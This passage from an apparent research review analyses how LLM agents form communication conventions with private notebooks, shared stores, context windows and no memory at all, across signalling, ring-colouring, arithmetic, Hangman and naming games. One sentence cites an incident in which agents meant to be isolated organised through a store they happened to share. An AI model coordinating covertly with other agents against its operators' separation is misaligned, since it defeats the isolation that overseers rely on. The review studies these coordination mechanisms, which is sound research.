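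The shared table did best by a wide margin, but it differs from a notebook in three ways: both agents read it, a program writes it, and it contains only successful rounds. Anand and colleagues have some evidence on whether the third matters. In their second game there were 216 objects and 20 candidates, and the receiver learned only whether its choice was right. They changed the receiver's 19-round window so that it dropped failures before successes. In one paired comparison, the average number of successes in view rose from 1.6 to 13.2 and accuracy rose from 0.091 to 0.145. In another, successes rose from 1.1 to 15.1 and accuracy from 0.055 to 0.096. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05, so these gains were small.

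Giving the receiver the sender's own rule had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 0.060 to 0.968 in a separate test with an empty window. The receiver could apply the rule but could not work it out from examples. A similar difficulty may explain why the shared table succeeded, since Talebirad and colleagues' other designs all left the receiver to infer the sender's code. That inference is much easier in their game, though, because there are only eight objects and the agents get full feedback.

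### Spare signals

Identifying one of eight equally likely objects takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is also what one of eight equally likely messages can carry. An information-theoretic argument suggests that a channel of about this size should be best, because it is just large enough for a perfect code, with no messages left over. Talebirad and colleagues tested this by varying the number of possible messages from 4 to 125, with one run for each combination of message set and memory condition.

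| Alphabet and message length | Possible messages | Notebook: accuracy | Notebook: collisions | Window only: accuracy | Window only: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters, length 2 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.875 | 0.48 | 0.875 |
| 2 letters, length 3 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.875 |
| 3 letters, length 2 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.625 |
| 4 letters, length 2 | 16 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5 letters, length 2 | 25 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
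| 3 letters, length 3 | 27 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 4 letters, length 3 | 64 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 5 letters, length 3 | 125 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The design with the notebook scored higher in seven of the table's eight rows, and averaged 11 points higher across all eight. Both designs did worst with eight messages.

Talebirad and colleagues also conclude that longer messages are harder to agree on, because three-letter messages did worse than two-letter ones when the number of possibilities was similar. But in those comparisons the longer messages also used a smaller alphabet. For pairs with notebooks, results rise with alphabet size, with no overlap between the ranges: 0.40 to 0.54 with two letters, 0.58 to 0.68 with three, 0.76 to 0.86 with four, and 0.88 to 0.90 with five. With only one run per row, this pattern could be luck, but alphabet size fits the results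 at least as well as message length does.

They then repeated three of the conditions.

| Possible messages | Runs per design | Notebook | Window only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.747 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.760 | 0.580 |

Eight messages work much worse than 25 because they leave the sender few free messages for fixing a collision, where two objects share a message. Suppose the sender has used AAB for both the small and the large red circle, and each of the other six objects has its own message, so seven messages are in use. With 25 messages, 18 are free, and a sender that tries one of the other 24 at random for the large red circle will pick a free one 75 per cent of the time. The receiver then learns from the feedback what the new message means. With eight messages, only one is free, and a random try finds it one time in seven. Any other choice gives the large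 red circle a message that another object already uses, which replaces one collision with another.

Collisions are also more likely to arise when there are fewer messages. If the sender picked each object's first message at random, all eight would be different 0.2 per cent of the time with eight messages to choose from, 29 per cent with 25 and 63 per cent with 64. A sender that checks its window can do better, but it has to find the right free message every time. Once a collision exists, the agents have little reason to look for it, since one shared message lowers a perfect reader's accuracy by only five points.

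Talebirad and colleagues found that a collision from the first few rounds usually lasted for the rest of the game. Runs with eight messages scored either 0.66 or more or 0.56 or less, and the order of the early targets seemed to determine which. The average of 0.542 therefore describes few of the runs. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that simple learners can also get stuck permanently with a code in which some states share a signal and others have several. A notebook doesn't prevent this, because an agent can write down a colliding code as easily as a good one.

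However, the shortage of spare signals is only part of the explanation. Each of the eight messages has three letters, each A or B, and each object has three features, each with two possible values. The agents could have used the first letter for colour, the second for shape and the third for size. This code has no collisions, fits in one line of a notebook and needs no spare messages, so a model that found it at the start would have nothing to repair.

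Anand and colleagues' first game supports this reading. It had 4,096 objects and exactly 4,096 messages, so again there were no spare messages. Periodically, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each agent's recent results and rewrote its instructions, working on the two agents separately. Both sets of instructions ended up with the same code, a fixed block of three symbols for each letter, and the pair scored 0.906 on objects it had never played. The second game had spare messages, with 256 for 216 objects, but no letter-by-letter code fits into its eight-symbol messages. The agents had to treat the whole object as a number in base 6 and write it in binary. Even after several improvements to the system, nine of ten runs found only part of the rule and averaged 0.141, while the tenth scored 0.878. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting, all four runs succeeded. A simple rule that fits the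 channel seems to matter more than spare messages, provided that something in the system can find it.

The repeated runs with 25 and 64 messages also show that accuracy and collisions don't always move together. Each run's late accuracy is a count out of 50, so we can work out the individual scores from the published means and spreads.

| Possible messages | Notebook runs | Window-only runs |
|---|---|---|
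| 25 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.84 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.86, 0.74, 0.68 | 0.74, 0.52, 0.48 |

The three notebook runs with 25 messages look almost identical, but their collision rates must have been 0, 0.25 and 0.75. In the run with a rate of 0.75, six of the eight objects shared a message with another object, which was hidden because the reader chose from only four candidates. With 64 messages, each notebook run had at most two colliding objects, and a perfect reader would have scored at least 0.95, but the actual scores were much lower. The collision rate is based only on each object's most frequent message, so it doesn't show when a sender uses several messages for the same object.

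Talebirad and colleagues think that the sender's code usually limits a pair more than the receiver's reading of it. Most senders used six or fewer different messages for the eight objects, and the receivers did nearly as well as any fixed reading of those messages allowed. They suggest rewarding senders for keeping messages distinct, which a perfect code of this kind requires. Anand and colleagues tried something close to this in their second game, by marking down any rewritten instructions that led the sender to use one message for two objects. In four of seven attempts, the sender settled on a regular code, with an average of 4.5 colliding objects out of 216. Even then, accuracy reached only about 0.10, because the receiver had not yet learned the code.

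### Longer windows

With 64 messages, window-only agents may simply need a longer window. To test this, Talebirad and colleagues ran one game at each of four window lengths. Each of the eight objects is equally likely to be the target, so we can calculate how often the window contains an earlier round with the current target.

| Window (rounds) | Average appearances of each object | Chance that the target is missing | Window-only accuracy, 64 messages |
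|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 51% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 26% | 0.34 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 7% | 0.52 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.52 |

Doubling the window from 20 rounds to 40 did not improve results, but a pair with notebooks and a window of only ten rounds reached 0.94. That figure probably overstates how well notebooks work, since the three notebook runs with a 20-round window averaged 0.76, but even the worst of those three did better than any window-only run in the table.

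Talebirad and colleagues conclude that window-only agents have no way to consolidate what they learn. In their account, a convention disappears when the rounds that established it leave the window, and as the number of possible messages grows, a window of fixed length contains less evidence about each one.

The second part of this account does not follow from the set-up, because there are eight objects however many messages are possible. A sender that kept to one message per object would use eight of the 64, and each would appear an average of 2.5 times in a 20-round window, the same as with 25 possible messages. There is less evidence for each message only if the sender keeps introducing new ones. Talebirad and colleagues do mention this, but it is a fault in the sender's behavior, and the larger message set only allows more of it.

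Forgetting can't be the main cause either, because with a 40-round window the sender could see an earlier message for the target in 99.5 per cent of rounds. Consistently copying that message would have given the pair a stable code without a notebook. More likely, senders do not reliably reuse messages they can see.

Some independent evidence suggests that language models are bad at this. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a list of 15 objects with an invented word for each. The model picked the right word from a set of options 97 per cent of the time, but when it had to write the word itself, it was right only 45 per cent of the time, even though the answer was in the prompt. The words had up to four syllables, and Llama 3 is an older model, so gpt-5.4-mini may well copy more accurately.

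Even a sender that tries to follow precedent may find conflicting examples in its window. If it has called the small red square AC, then BD, then AC again, it has to decide which is the convention. This is a practical form of Goyal and Janssen's objection. A notebook line such as "small red square = AC" records a decision, so the sender only has to apply it.

Anand and colleagues more cleanly separated forming a code from preserving it. In their first game, one pair scored 0.906 with neither a window of past rounds nor a carried-over rule, and 0.892 with both, so the rewritten instructions were enough to preserve the code. But a pair that had no window at any stage reached only 0.451 through rewriting. The sender's instructions contained a clean code, and the receiver's did not. The agents needed to see past rounds while they were forming the code, but not afterwards.

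With 25 messages, Talebirad and colleagues' pairs did better as the window grew from 5 rounds to 20. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.80 with the window alone, and from 0.64 to 0.88 with notebooks. At 40 rounds, accuracy was lower, at 0.70 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that about 20 rounds is the best length, but drops of ten and eight points in single runs are too small to establish that.

Longer windows may also matter more when feedback is poorer. In Talebirad and colleagues' game, all 20 rounds in the window show what a message meant. In Anand and colleagues' second game, only successful rounds showed this. Before they changed which rounds the window kept, its 19 rounds contained an average of 1.17 successes, and nearly a third of the time they contained none. Three successes are usually enough to identify the base-6 rule, but only if the receiver already knows what type of rule to look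 for. At that rate, the window would have had to be 47 rounds long to contain three on average.

### Convention drift

In some of the games with notebooks, accuracy fell towards the end. Based on the senders' notebooks, Talebirad and colleagues identified convention drift as a likely cause. The sender would reassign an established message to a different object, which made everything the receiver had learned about that message misleading.

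Suppose AC has meant the small red square for 100 rounds and both agents have recorded this in their notebooks. The sender then rewrites its notebook and assigns AC to the large red square. The next time the large red square is the target, there is a 3/7 chance that the small one is also among the candidates, in which case the receiver will confidently pick it. Otherwise, no candidate matches the receiver's note, so it has to guess or eliminate objects whose messages it knows. The feedback shows the receiver the new meaning, but its old note may still be there, and the sender may change the code again before the receiver has adjusted.

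The drift probably comes from letting the agent rewrite the whole notebook each round. Prompt length was not the cause, since the sender's input stayed at about 780 tokens from round 25 to round 200, which is tiny for a current model. Without a count of how often senders reassigned messages, it is hard to know how much of the late decline the drift explains. It is also unclear whether notebooks make drift more or less common, because window-only agents leave no notes to compare, though their high collision rates suggest that they reassign messages too.

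Talebirad and colleagues propose telling the sender to treat established meanings as fixed. Anand and colleagues' sender already had a similar instruction. The program carried the sender's latest rule from round to round, and the sender was told to repeat it unchanged unless a past round contradicted it, and not to drop a working rule just because the last round had failed. Before the instructions were rewritten, pairs in the first game scored 0.246 with this carried-over rule and a window, and 0.333 with neither. Keeping a rule helps only if the other agent knows it, and the receiver in that game had few ways to learn it. In Talebirad and colleagues' game, the same instruction would presumably have reduced drift once a pair had a good code, but it could also have made the collisions in the eight-message runs harder to repair.

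One of Anand and colleagues' failed runs shows how persistent text can turn a good convention into a forbidden one. The rewriting model first gave the sender the correct base-6 rule, but the receiver did not know the rule and scored no better than chance. At the next rewrite, the model took the failed rounds as evidence against the code and banned it in the sender's new instructions. These told the sender to use a separate block for each letter, even though they also said that such blocks would not fit into the message. The sender did not go back to the base-6 rule for the rest of the run. A score of zero could have come from a bad code or from a good one that the receiver had yet to learn, but the stored text allowed for only the first explanation.

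### How much the notebook explains

Conventions can still converge without a notebook. Window-only pairs with 25 messages scored 0.66, 0.78 and 0.80, about three times the score expected from guessing. With 64 messages they still scored 0.48, 0.52 and 0.74. A perfect reader would score about 0.5 using a code that only divides the objects into two groups of four, so even the weaker pairs probably shared part of a code. The only result close to guessing is the 0.34 with a ten-round window. Two agents with no code would score at least that high about one time in ten.

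The evidence that notebooks improve a code is stronger, but still weak. With 25 messages, all three notebook runs beat all three window-only runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if memory made no difference. With 64 messages, the best window-only run matched or beat two of the three notebook runs. With 8 messages the averages are equal, and with 27 they differ by one round in 150. The evidence for an effect of spare messages is somewhat stronger. For pairs with notebooks, Talebirad and colleagues found that a gap as large as the one between 8 and 25 messages would arise by chance 2.4 per cent of the time.

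It is also unclear why a notebook helps. An agent that writes notes has to think about the code as a whole in every round, which might improve its choices even if the program threw the notes away. None of the five designs tests this. Adding a comparison with an agent that wrote a note each round but never saw it again would separate the benefit of writing from the benefit of remembering.

The comparison also involves a single small model. A later paper, *Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), used the same game with another model, Gemma 4 31B, but gave every agent a notebook, so it does not show whether window-only agents would have done worse. Games lasted 40 rounds, and messages had one, two or three letters from a three-letter alphabet. The experimenters recorded the shortest message length at which a pair got at least 85 per cent of the last ten rounds right.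 In each of two batches of three seeds with independent random targets, two seeds needed three letters and one needed two.

Gemma apparently did well within 40 rounds using the same 27 messages that gpt-5.4-mini still struggled with after 150. But the bar was low. In practice it was nine correct answers out of ten, which two agents would reach about a third of the time even if their code failed to distinguish the objects in four pairs.

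The same experiment shows that a score can depend heavily on the order of the targets. When each target had a 95 per cent chance of being the same as the last, one letter was enough for every seed, because only a few of the eight objects came up in a whole game. When the targets cycled through all eight objects in a fixed order that the agents did not know, every seed needed three letters. The agents did not manage to use this predictable sequence to shorten their messages, even though it repeated five times. Talebirad and colleagues plan a test that deletes the record of past rounds and keeps only the learned meanings. This would directly measure how much of a code the notes can carry.

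## When private notes are enough and when they are not

In the signalling game of the previous section, the notebooks were private, but both agents learned the true target after every round. Each agent therefore kept getting new evidence of how its partner used the code, and the notebook only had to preserve that evidence. In other tasks, agents see less of each other, or nothing.

### Agents that keep moving together

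*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) places LLM agents in a ring and asks each to pick one of two colours so that it differs from both neighbours. All the agents choose at the same time, and each sees only its two neighbours. The rings have 3, 5 or 11 agents. Because these numbers are odd, the colours cannot alternate all the way round, so the best possible result is one conflict, a pair of neighbours with the same colour.

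Suppose three agents in a ring all start red. Each sees two red neighbours and switches to blue, then sees two blue neighbours and switches back. As long as they all follow this rule, they keep switching together forever. If one agent waits while the other two switch, only one pair still matches, which is the fewest possible in a ring of three with two colours.

At every step, the program showed each agent its identity number, the full history of its own and its neighbours' colours, and the private note it had written on the previous step. The agent returned a colour and a rewritten note, in which it marked each strategy as new, modified or unchanged. Each run lasted 15 steps, and each condition had five runs.

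In one run on the ring of five, the agents used o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. At step 1, agents 1, 2 and 5 had a simple rule in their notes, to pick a colour their neighbours weren't using, and the ring began to oscillate. By step 3, each of the three had separately written a rule to hold its colour or to switch less readily. They kept their colours while agents 3 and 4 switched again. With part of the ring now still, the agents had resolved all but the one unavoidable conflict by step 4. A note from a run on the ring of eleven has a typical version of the new rule: "If in conflict, wait one turn before switching".

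This rule works only if the agents don't all adopt it at once. Five agents that started waiting at the same step would also switch at the same step. Randomness in the model's output or the identity numbers could make them differ, as inertia did for the mismatched diners in Young's model.

In a smaller test on the ring of three, an agent using GPT-5.1 wrote that the agent with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. This is a convention in Lewis's sense, since choosing the largest number would have worked just as well. But a private note records only one agent's version of the convention. If agent 1 wrote that the largest number switches and agent 3 wrote that the smallest does, neither would switch, and agent 2 would stay under either rule. On the next step, all three would see that the colours hadn't changed, but they wouldn't know why.

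### Better than chance, sometimes

Parsaee and colleagues score each run by how close the number of conflicts stays, on average, to the best possible number. A score of 100 means the ring stayed at that number throughout, and 0 means it was no better than at the start. A separate stability score gives the percentage of steps on which conflicts did not increase.

| Score | o3 | GPT-4.1 Nano | Random colours | Simple program, updating with probability 0.3 |
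|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, ring of 3 | 72.5 | 1.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Closeness, ring of 5 | 57.5 | 4.4 | 54.4 | 80.0 |
| Closeness, ring of 11 | 69.9 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| Stability, ring of 3 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 89.3 |
| Stability, ring of 5 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 85.3 | 93.3 |
| Stability, ring of 11 | 99.0 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 |

Random colours do surprisingly well because neighbours match only half the time, which leaves a ring of *n* agents with *n*/2 conflicts on average. If all the agents start on the same colour, the ring starts with *n* conflicts and the expected score is (*n* − *n*/2)/(*n* − 1), or 75, 62.5 and 55 per cent for the three sizes. The measured scores are a little lower. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, did far worse than chance because its agents almost never left the loop.

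On the two smaller rings, o3 beat random colours by only three or four points, too little to mean much with five runs. It scored clearly higher on the ring of eleven, and was clearly more stable on all three rings. On the ring of three, every colouring is either all one colour or as good as possible, so o3's score of 72.5 means its agents were deadlocked for just over a quarter of the run. Once they escaped, they almost never fell back, whereas random agents kept reaching a good colouring by chance and then losing it.

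However, stability means little on its own. GPT-4.1 Nano matched o3's stability score of 98.7 on the ring of three because a ring that already has the maximum number of conflicts cannot get worse.

The simple program writes no notes, yet it came closer to the optimum than o3 on every ring. Agents therefore need only a little randomness about when they move to escape this deadlock. Unlike the program, the o3 agents nearly always stopped changing colours once they reached the optimum. Two neighbours still share a colour at that point, and neither would gain by switching, but an agent that sees only its neighbours can't be sure that the whole ring can do no better.

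### What the notes contributed

All the language-model agents in LoopBench wrote notes, including the ones that failed, so the experiment cannot show how much the notes helped. Its comparison between o3 and GPT-4.1 Nano changes the model and keeps the memory design the same. Talebirad and colleagues, whose group overlaps with LoopBench's, later cited it as showing that agents escape deadlock "only when memory structures support emergent symmetry breaking", but the experiment does not support the word "only".

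The notes were also less needed than in the signalling game, because the program included the whole history of colours an agent had seen in its prompt. A note could preserve a plan, but an agent without one could have worked out the plan again from that history. Removing the notes but keeping the history would test whether the notes make a difference.

A small transfer test comes closer to isolating the effect of the notes' content. On the ring of three, agents using o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, consistently failed to escape. When Parsaee and colleagues added the final strategies from a successful o3 run to the o3-mini agents' starting prompts, the agents escaped in two of three trials. Even if o3-mini failed in all five ordinary runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

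If the effect is real, agents can benefit from notes they did not write, so the benefit does not come only from the thinking that goes into writing them. But an experimenter chose the transferred strategies, which were already known to work together, so the notes were no longer private records of what each agent had learned. Handing them out was closer to giving agents a convention than to letting them form one.

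### Two halves of one calculation

The agents in LoopBench can see their neighbours, but those in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cannot. Each run, called a world, has four agents with short arithmetic tasks. Two of the tasks are halves of one calculation, and the other two can be solved alone. No prompt mentions any other agent. Each agent can list, read and write entries in a store, described in its prompt as a way to avoid repeating intermediate work.

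In one world, agent A had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and report C_A times C_B. Agent B had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report the same product. Neither had the other's number. The model was OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, and the store was shared.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store: empty | Lists the store: empty |
| 1 | Writes C_A = 39 | Writes C_B = 34 |
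| 2 | Lists the store and sees C_B | Lists the store and sees C_A |
| 3 | Reads C_B | Reads C_A |
| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

The experimenters then gave each agent a store that only it could use, and kept the prompts and commands the same. They also tested the effect of one clause in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". A second researcher had rebuilt the whole system from a written protocol, and both versions ran every condition in 50 worlds. The table gives the results for gpt-6-astra, with the original system first and the rebuilt one second.

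| Store | Clause about rechecking | Worlds where either partner wrote to the store | Worlds where both submitted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

The zeros with a private store are unsurprising, since the task gives an agent no way to work out the other half. Even the best guess at the digit sum of a random six-digit number is right only about 6 per cent of the time, and both agents would have to guess correctly. The private store preserved each agent's own result perfectly, but the agent still lacked the other half. With the clause in place, agents used a private store more than a shared one, repeatedly checking for a value that could not arrive.

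A shared store didn't guarantee success either. Without the clause about rechecking, the number of worlds in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions. All the paired agents looked at the store on their first step, when it was empty, and their partner's first entry typically appeared one step later. With the clause, 99 of the 100 paired agents in one version and 97 in the other looked again after that entry appeared, but none did without it. Talebirad and colleagues' shared table avoided this problem because the program showed it to both agents.

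Other models failed for a different reason: they rarely or never left a result for a partner to find. In the original version, with a shared store and the clause, at least one of the paired claude-sonnet-5 agents wrote a result in only 10 of 50 worlds, and the pair never succeeded. In the main study, paired gemini-3.7-flash agents wrote nothing in 100 worlds of the original version. Both models could use results that were already in the store. When the experimenters put both halves there beforehand, in two tests of 50 worlds each, claude-sonnet-5 succeeded in 48 and 50 worlds, and gemini-3.7-flash succeeded in all 50 both times.

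There is no sign that the agents wrote for anyone else's benefit. In the table above, gpt-6-astra wrote about equally often whether the store was shared or private. An agent keeping notes for itself would do the same, and its notes would reach its partner only because the store was shared.

The experiment tests whether information passes between agents, not whether they can invent a convention. The task text supplied the names C_A and C_B, so both agents already knew what to call the missing value. If each had chosen its own name, A might have saved its result as "digit_sum" while B looked for "first_half".

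Copies of one model may choose the same name anyway, and this is not always useful. In the world described above, the two agents with separate tasks both saved their results as "eighth_term", and the second result overwrote the first. The first agent read back 77, recognised it as wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

Abrahamsson and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another organised through a store they happened to share.

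### Notes compared with messages

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) compared private notes with messages between agents in ALEM, a survival game in which teams explore, mine, build and fight. Some tasks need several agents to act on the same target at once, and others need one to finish what another has started. Each agent sees its last eight observations and actions, keeps a private scratchpad and can broadcast messages.

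The experimenters removed one feature at a time on the hardest setting. The scores give the percentage of the maximum reward for coordinated tasks.

| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7 | 5.5 |

Removing messages lowered Gemini's score by 70 per cent, while removing the scratchpad lowered it by 25 per cent. The second figure is uncertain, because there were only ten Gemini runs and the 95 per cent interval for the full set-up is 13.5 to 21.5. For Gemma, the scratchpad made almost no difference.

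The contents of the scratchpads suggest why. Gemini often wrote plans. Three-quarters of its entries contained words about the future, and about an eighth listed actions turn by turn, such as giving wood to a particular teammate on turn 11. Gemma mostly wrote a single line about its position and condition, which its next observation would usually have shown anyway. A plan can include a commitment to a teammate, and an agent that forgets it may leave that teammate waiting.

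No condition removed both the scratchpad and the messages, so it is unclear how much the notes depended on the messages. An agent that could not ask for help might have fewer commitments to write down. Agents without messages still saw some information about their teammates, including their health and resource requests, which may be one reason coordination did not fall to zero.

### When the missing information is the agent's own

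For some tasks, private memory is what an agent needs. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses it letter by letter. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a chatbot acting as host may choose a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat systems discard that reasoning before the next turn. The host then has only the public conversation, which does not contain the word.

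They prove that such a host cannot guarantee both to keep the word secret and to answer consistently. Suppose the conversation so far has revealed the pattern _ A _ E, which fits both GAME and CAKE, and the player guesses G. The host must fill in the first letter if the word is GAME and report a miss if the word is CAKE. But a host that sees only the conversation sees the same text in both cases, so even if it answers at random, its chance of giving each answer is the same for both words. It therefore can't be certain to give the right answer in both cases.

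The proof depends on the word being a free choice, not determined by the conversation. A host that always used the same word, or calculated one from the player's first message by a fixed rule, could work it out again each turn without remembering it. But anyone who knew the rule could work it out too. A language model that samples its answers is unlikely to pick the same word every time.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and asked the host for its word. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked whether each of five candidates that fitted the clues was the word. A host passed if it had not leaked the word earlier and if it confirmed only the word it revealed when asked. Each figure below is the percentage of 50 games that the host passed.

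| Memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Best of four retrieval systems | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Private note, rewritten when the agent chose | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private note, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The retrieval systems saved and looked up only material from the conversation, so they had no record of the secret. The private notes recorded it, and they worked best when the program made the agent update them every turn. Qwen3 32B passed 92 per cent of games this way, but only 12 per cent when it had to decide when to write. As with the shared store, a model might not use private notes even when they are available.

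Rewriting the whole note every turn did little harm here, where the host has one word to preserve and no reason to change it. In the signalling game, it probably caused the conventions to drift. The notes helped less in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness. When they rewrote the whole note every turn, the four models passed 70, 96, 18 and 56 per cent of the time.

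In these games, the host only has to stay consistent with its earlier choice. The player does not need to share the host's memory or know that it exists. A sender with a code must also use it consistently, but the receiver has to learn the code too.

### Copies that agree without any memory

Copies of one model can agree without any memory, as the one-round matching games in the first section showed. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

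The light could mean cat or dog, and either code would work equally well. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points, where *p* is the chance that Bob reads it as Alice intended. Alice should therefore use the light only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob shares her code.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well with a copy of itself. In a game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, it turned the light on for a cat and GPT-5.2 guessed dog. Each model's reasoning described its own code as the usual or natural one.

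Copies of the same model can also fail. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with itself, the pair failed in 53 per cent of games and lost 0.75 points on average. Telling a model that its partner was a copy made matters worse. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time without being told this, but only about 5 per cent of the time after being told. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. It seems to have acted as if its partner shared a code, although it had none itself.

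Other evidence suggests that copies of the same model have an advantage. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), isolated copies of a model tried to steer each other towards a target word with no shared memory. Pairs of different models consistently did worse. This is a confound for most of the experiments in this section and the previous one, where every agent in a run used the same model. Abrahamsson and colleagues, for example, did not test mixed groups.

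Mixed teams in ALEM had overall scores within 0.1 percentage points of the average for teams made up of each model alone. Their performance didn't collapse, but they didn't match their best member.

Repeated games can distinguish shared habits from real agreement. Hayler and colleagues had pairs play ten rounds of a game like the one with the cat and dog. Revealing the answer every time would earn 50 points, and a perfect code would earn 100. Grok averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7.

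In a harder version, Alice pressed one of two buttons, and a random wiring unknown to both players determined which signal Bob saw for each button. The players could no longer rely on a shared habit about what a signal means to agree on a code. The averages were still 82.0 and 77.0, so the pairs were probably working out conventions from earlier rounds. The agents had no notebook, but ten rounds of history fitted easily into a prompt.

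In another game, two players chose among five levers for ten rounds and scored a point whenever they picked the same one. Each saw the levers numbered in a different random order, so again they could not rely on a favourite number. If two players chose at random until they matched and then stayed with that lever, they would have matched by round *t* with probability 1 − 0.8^*t*. Summed over ten rounds, this gives an average of 6.4 points. Grok scored 6.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 7.2, so these models did about as well as this rule, which only requires remembering one lever.

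Written instructions can also stop a convention from forming. Hayler and colleagues gave agents a short text telling them to avoid any code that could be swapped for an equally good one. In the single-round game with the cat and dog, both models then removed the wall every time and earned a safe 5 points. The advice suits agents with no shared history, but in the simpler ten-round game it led both models to reveal the answer in every round. Both scored exactly 50, less than they had earned by building a code.

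More recent work shows that the gap between different models can change. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write programs that would play cooperative games with unknown partners. The models had up to two hours to test and revise their programs, whereas the coding agents in the earlier study wrote theirs in one attempt. Each finished program could use only its own observations and a private memory, and it made no calls to a language model.

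Private memory was enough for programs playing a cooking game because each program could watch what its partner did. Two layouts of the game required the players to establish a convention while playing. On these layouts, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate runs scored 172 and 218 when paired with each other, while the best of four earlier training methods scored 6 and 23. Programs by different models also worked together, though some of these pairs did worse than a program paired with itself. Chirra and colleagues found programs that signalled which convention they intended to use, noticed when a partner departed from it and then tried to establish another.

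### What a note cannot supply

A private note can help agents form or keep a convention only if they also learn how their partner behaves, whether through feedback after each round, a view of the partner's moves, a message or a shared store. Even then it may not be enough. GPT-4.1 Nano had notes and could see its neighbours' choices, but kept cycling without settling on a convention. Agents with the same habits may match without this information, but then the note has not contributed to their agreement.

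Talebirad and colleagues, in *Memory Is Communication*, propose a way to measure how far memory can replace messages. For a given task and target level of performance, they ask which combinations of memory and communication are sufficient, counting both in bits per decision. An agent may need fewer bits from its partner when its own past contains useful information. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' task, an agent's past contains nothing about its partner's number, so no amount of private memory can replace the missing message.

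An agent's actions can also carry information. In LoopBench, Talebirad and colleagues plan to count what agents learn from one another's visible moves against the same budget as explicit messages. By that measure, the agents on the ring communicate at every step, even though they cannot send messages.

Another of their planned tests involves a hidden state that sometimes changes between rounds. Suppose a partner is in one of two states and has a 5 per cent chance of switching each round. An agent's note of the state has a 95 per cent chance of being right after one round. After *k* rounds without new evidence, that chance is (1 + 0.9^*k*)/2, which is 67 per cent after ten rounds and 56 per cent after twenty. A note about a partner's code goes out of date in a similar way if the partner keeps changing the code, so the agent needs new evidence often enough to correct the note.

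## Memory length in groups and networks of agents

A group can disagree even when every agent sticks firmly to a convention, because different agents have settled on different ones. Several studies have tested how this depends on the number of past interactions each agent sees and on which agents interact with each other. Nearly all use the naming game, and none gives a notebook to some agents but not others.

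### One name among 24 agents

In Ashery and colleagues' main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters, and each agent saw its last five interactions. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, groups came to use a single letter, after about 15 population rounds for three of the models and longer for Llama 2, the oldest. If a population round has as many pairings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had played about 30 times by round 15 but could see only the last five.

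The agents did not know they belonged to a group. The prompt described one partner, so each agent read the choices of up to five different agents as the history of a single player. With only one thing to name, a short memory window was still enough for the agents to agree, and groups of 200 also agreed.

Groups of Llama 3 agents also reached agreement when they could choose from the whole alphabet, but this is weaker evidence of a convention because they always settled on A, which individual agents already strongly preferred before interacting with others.

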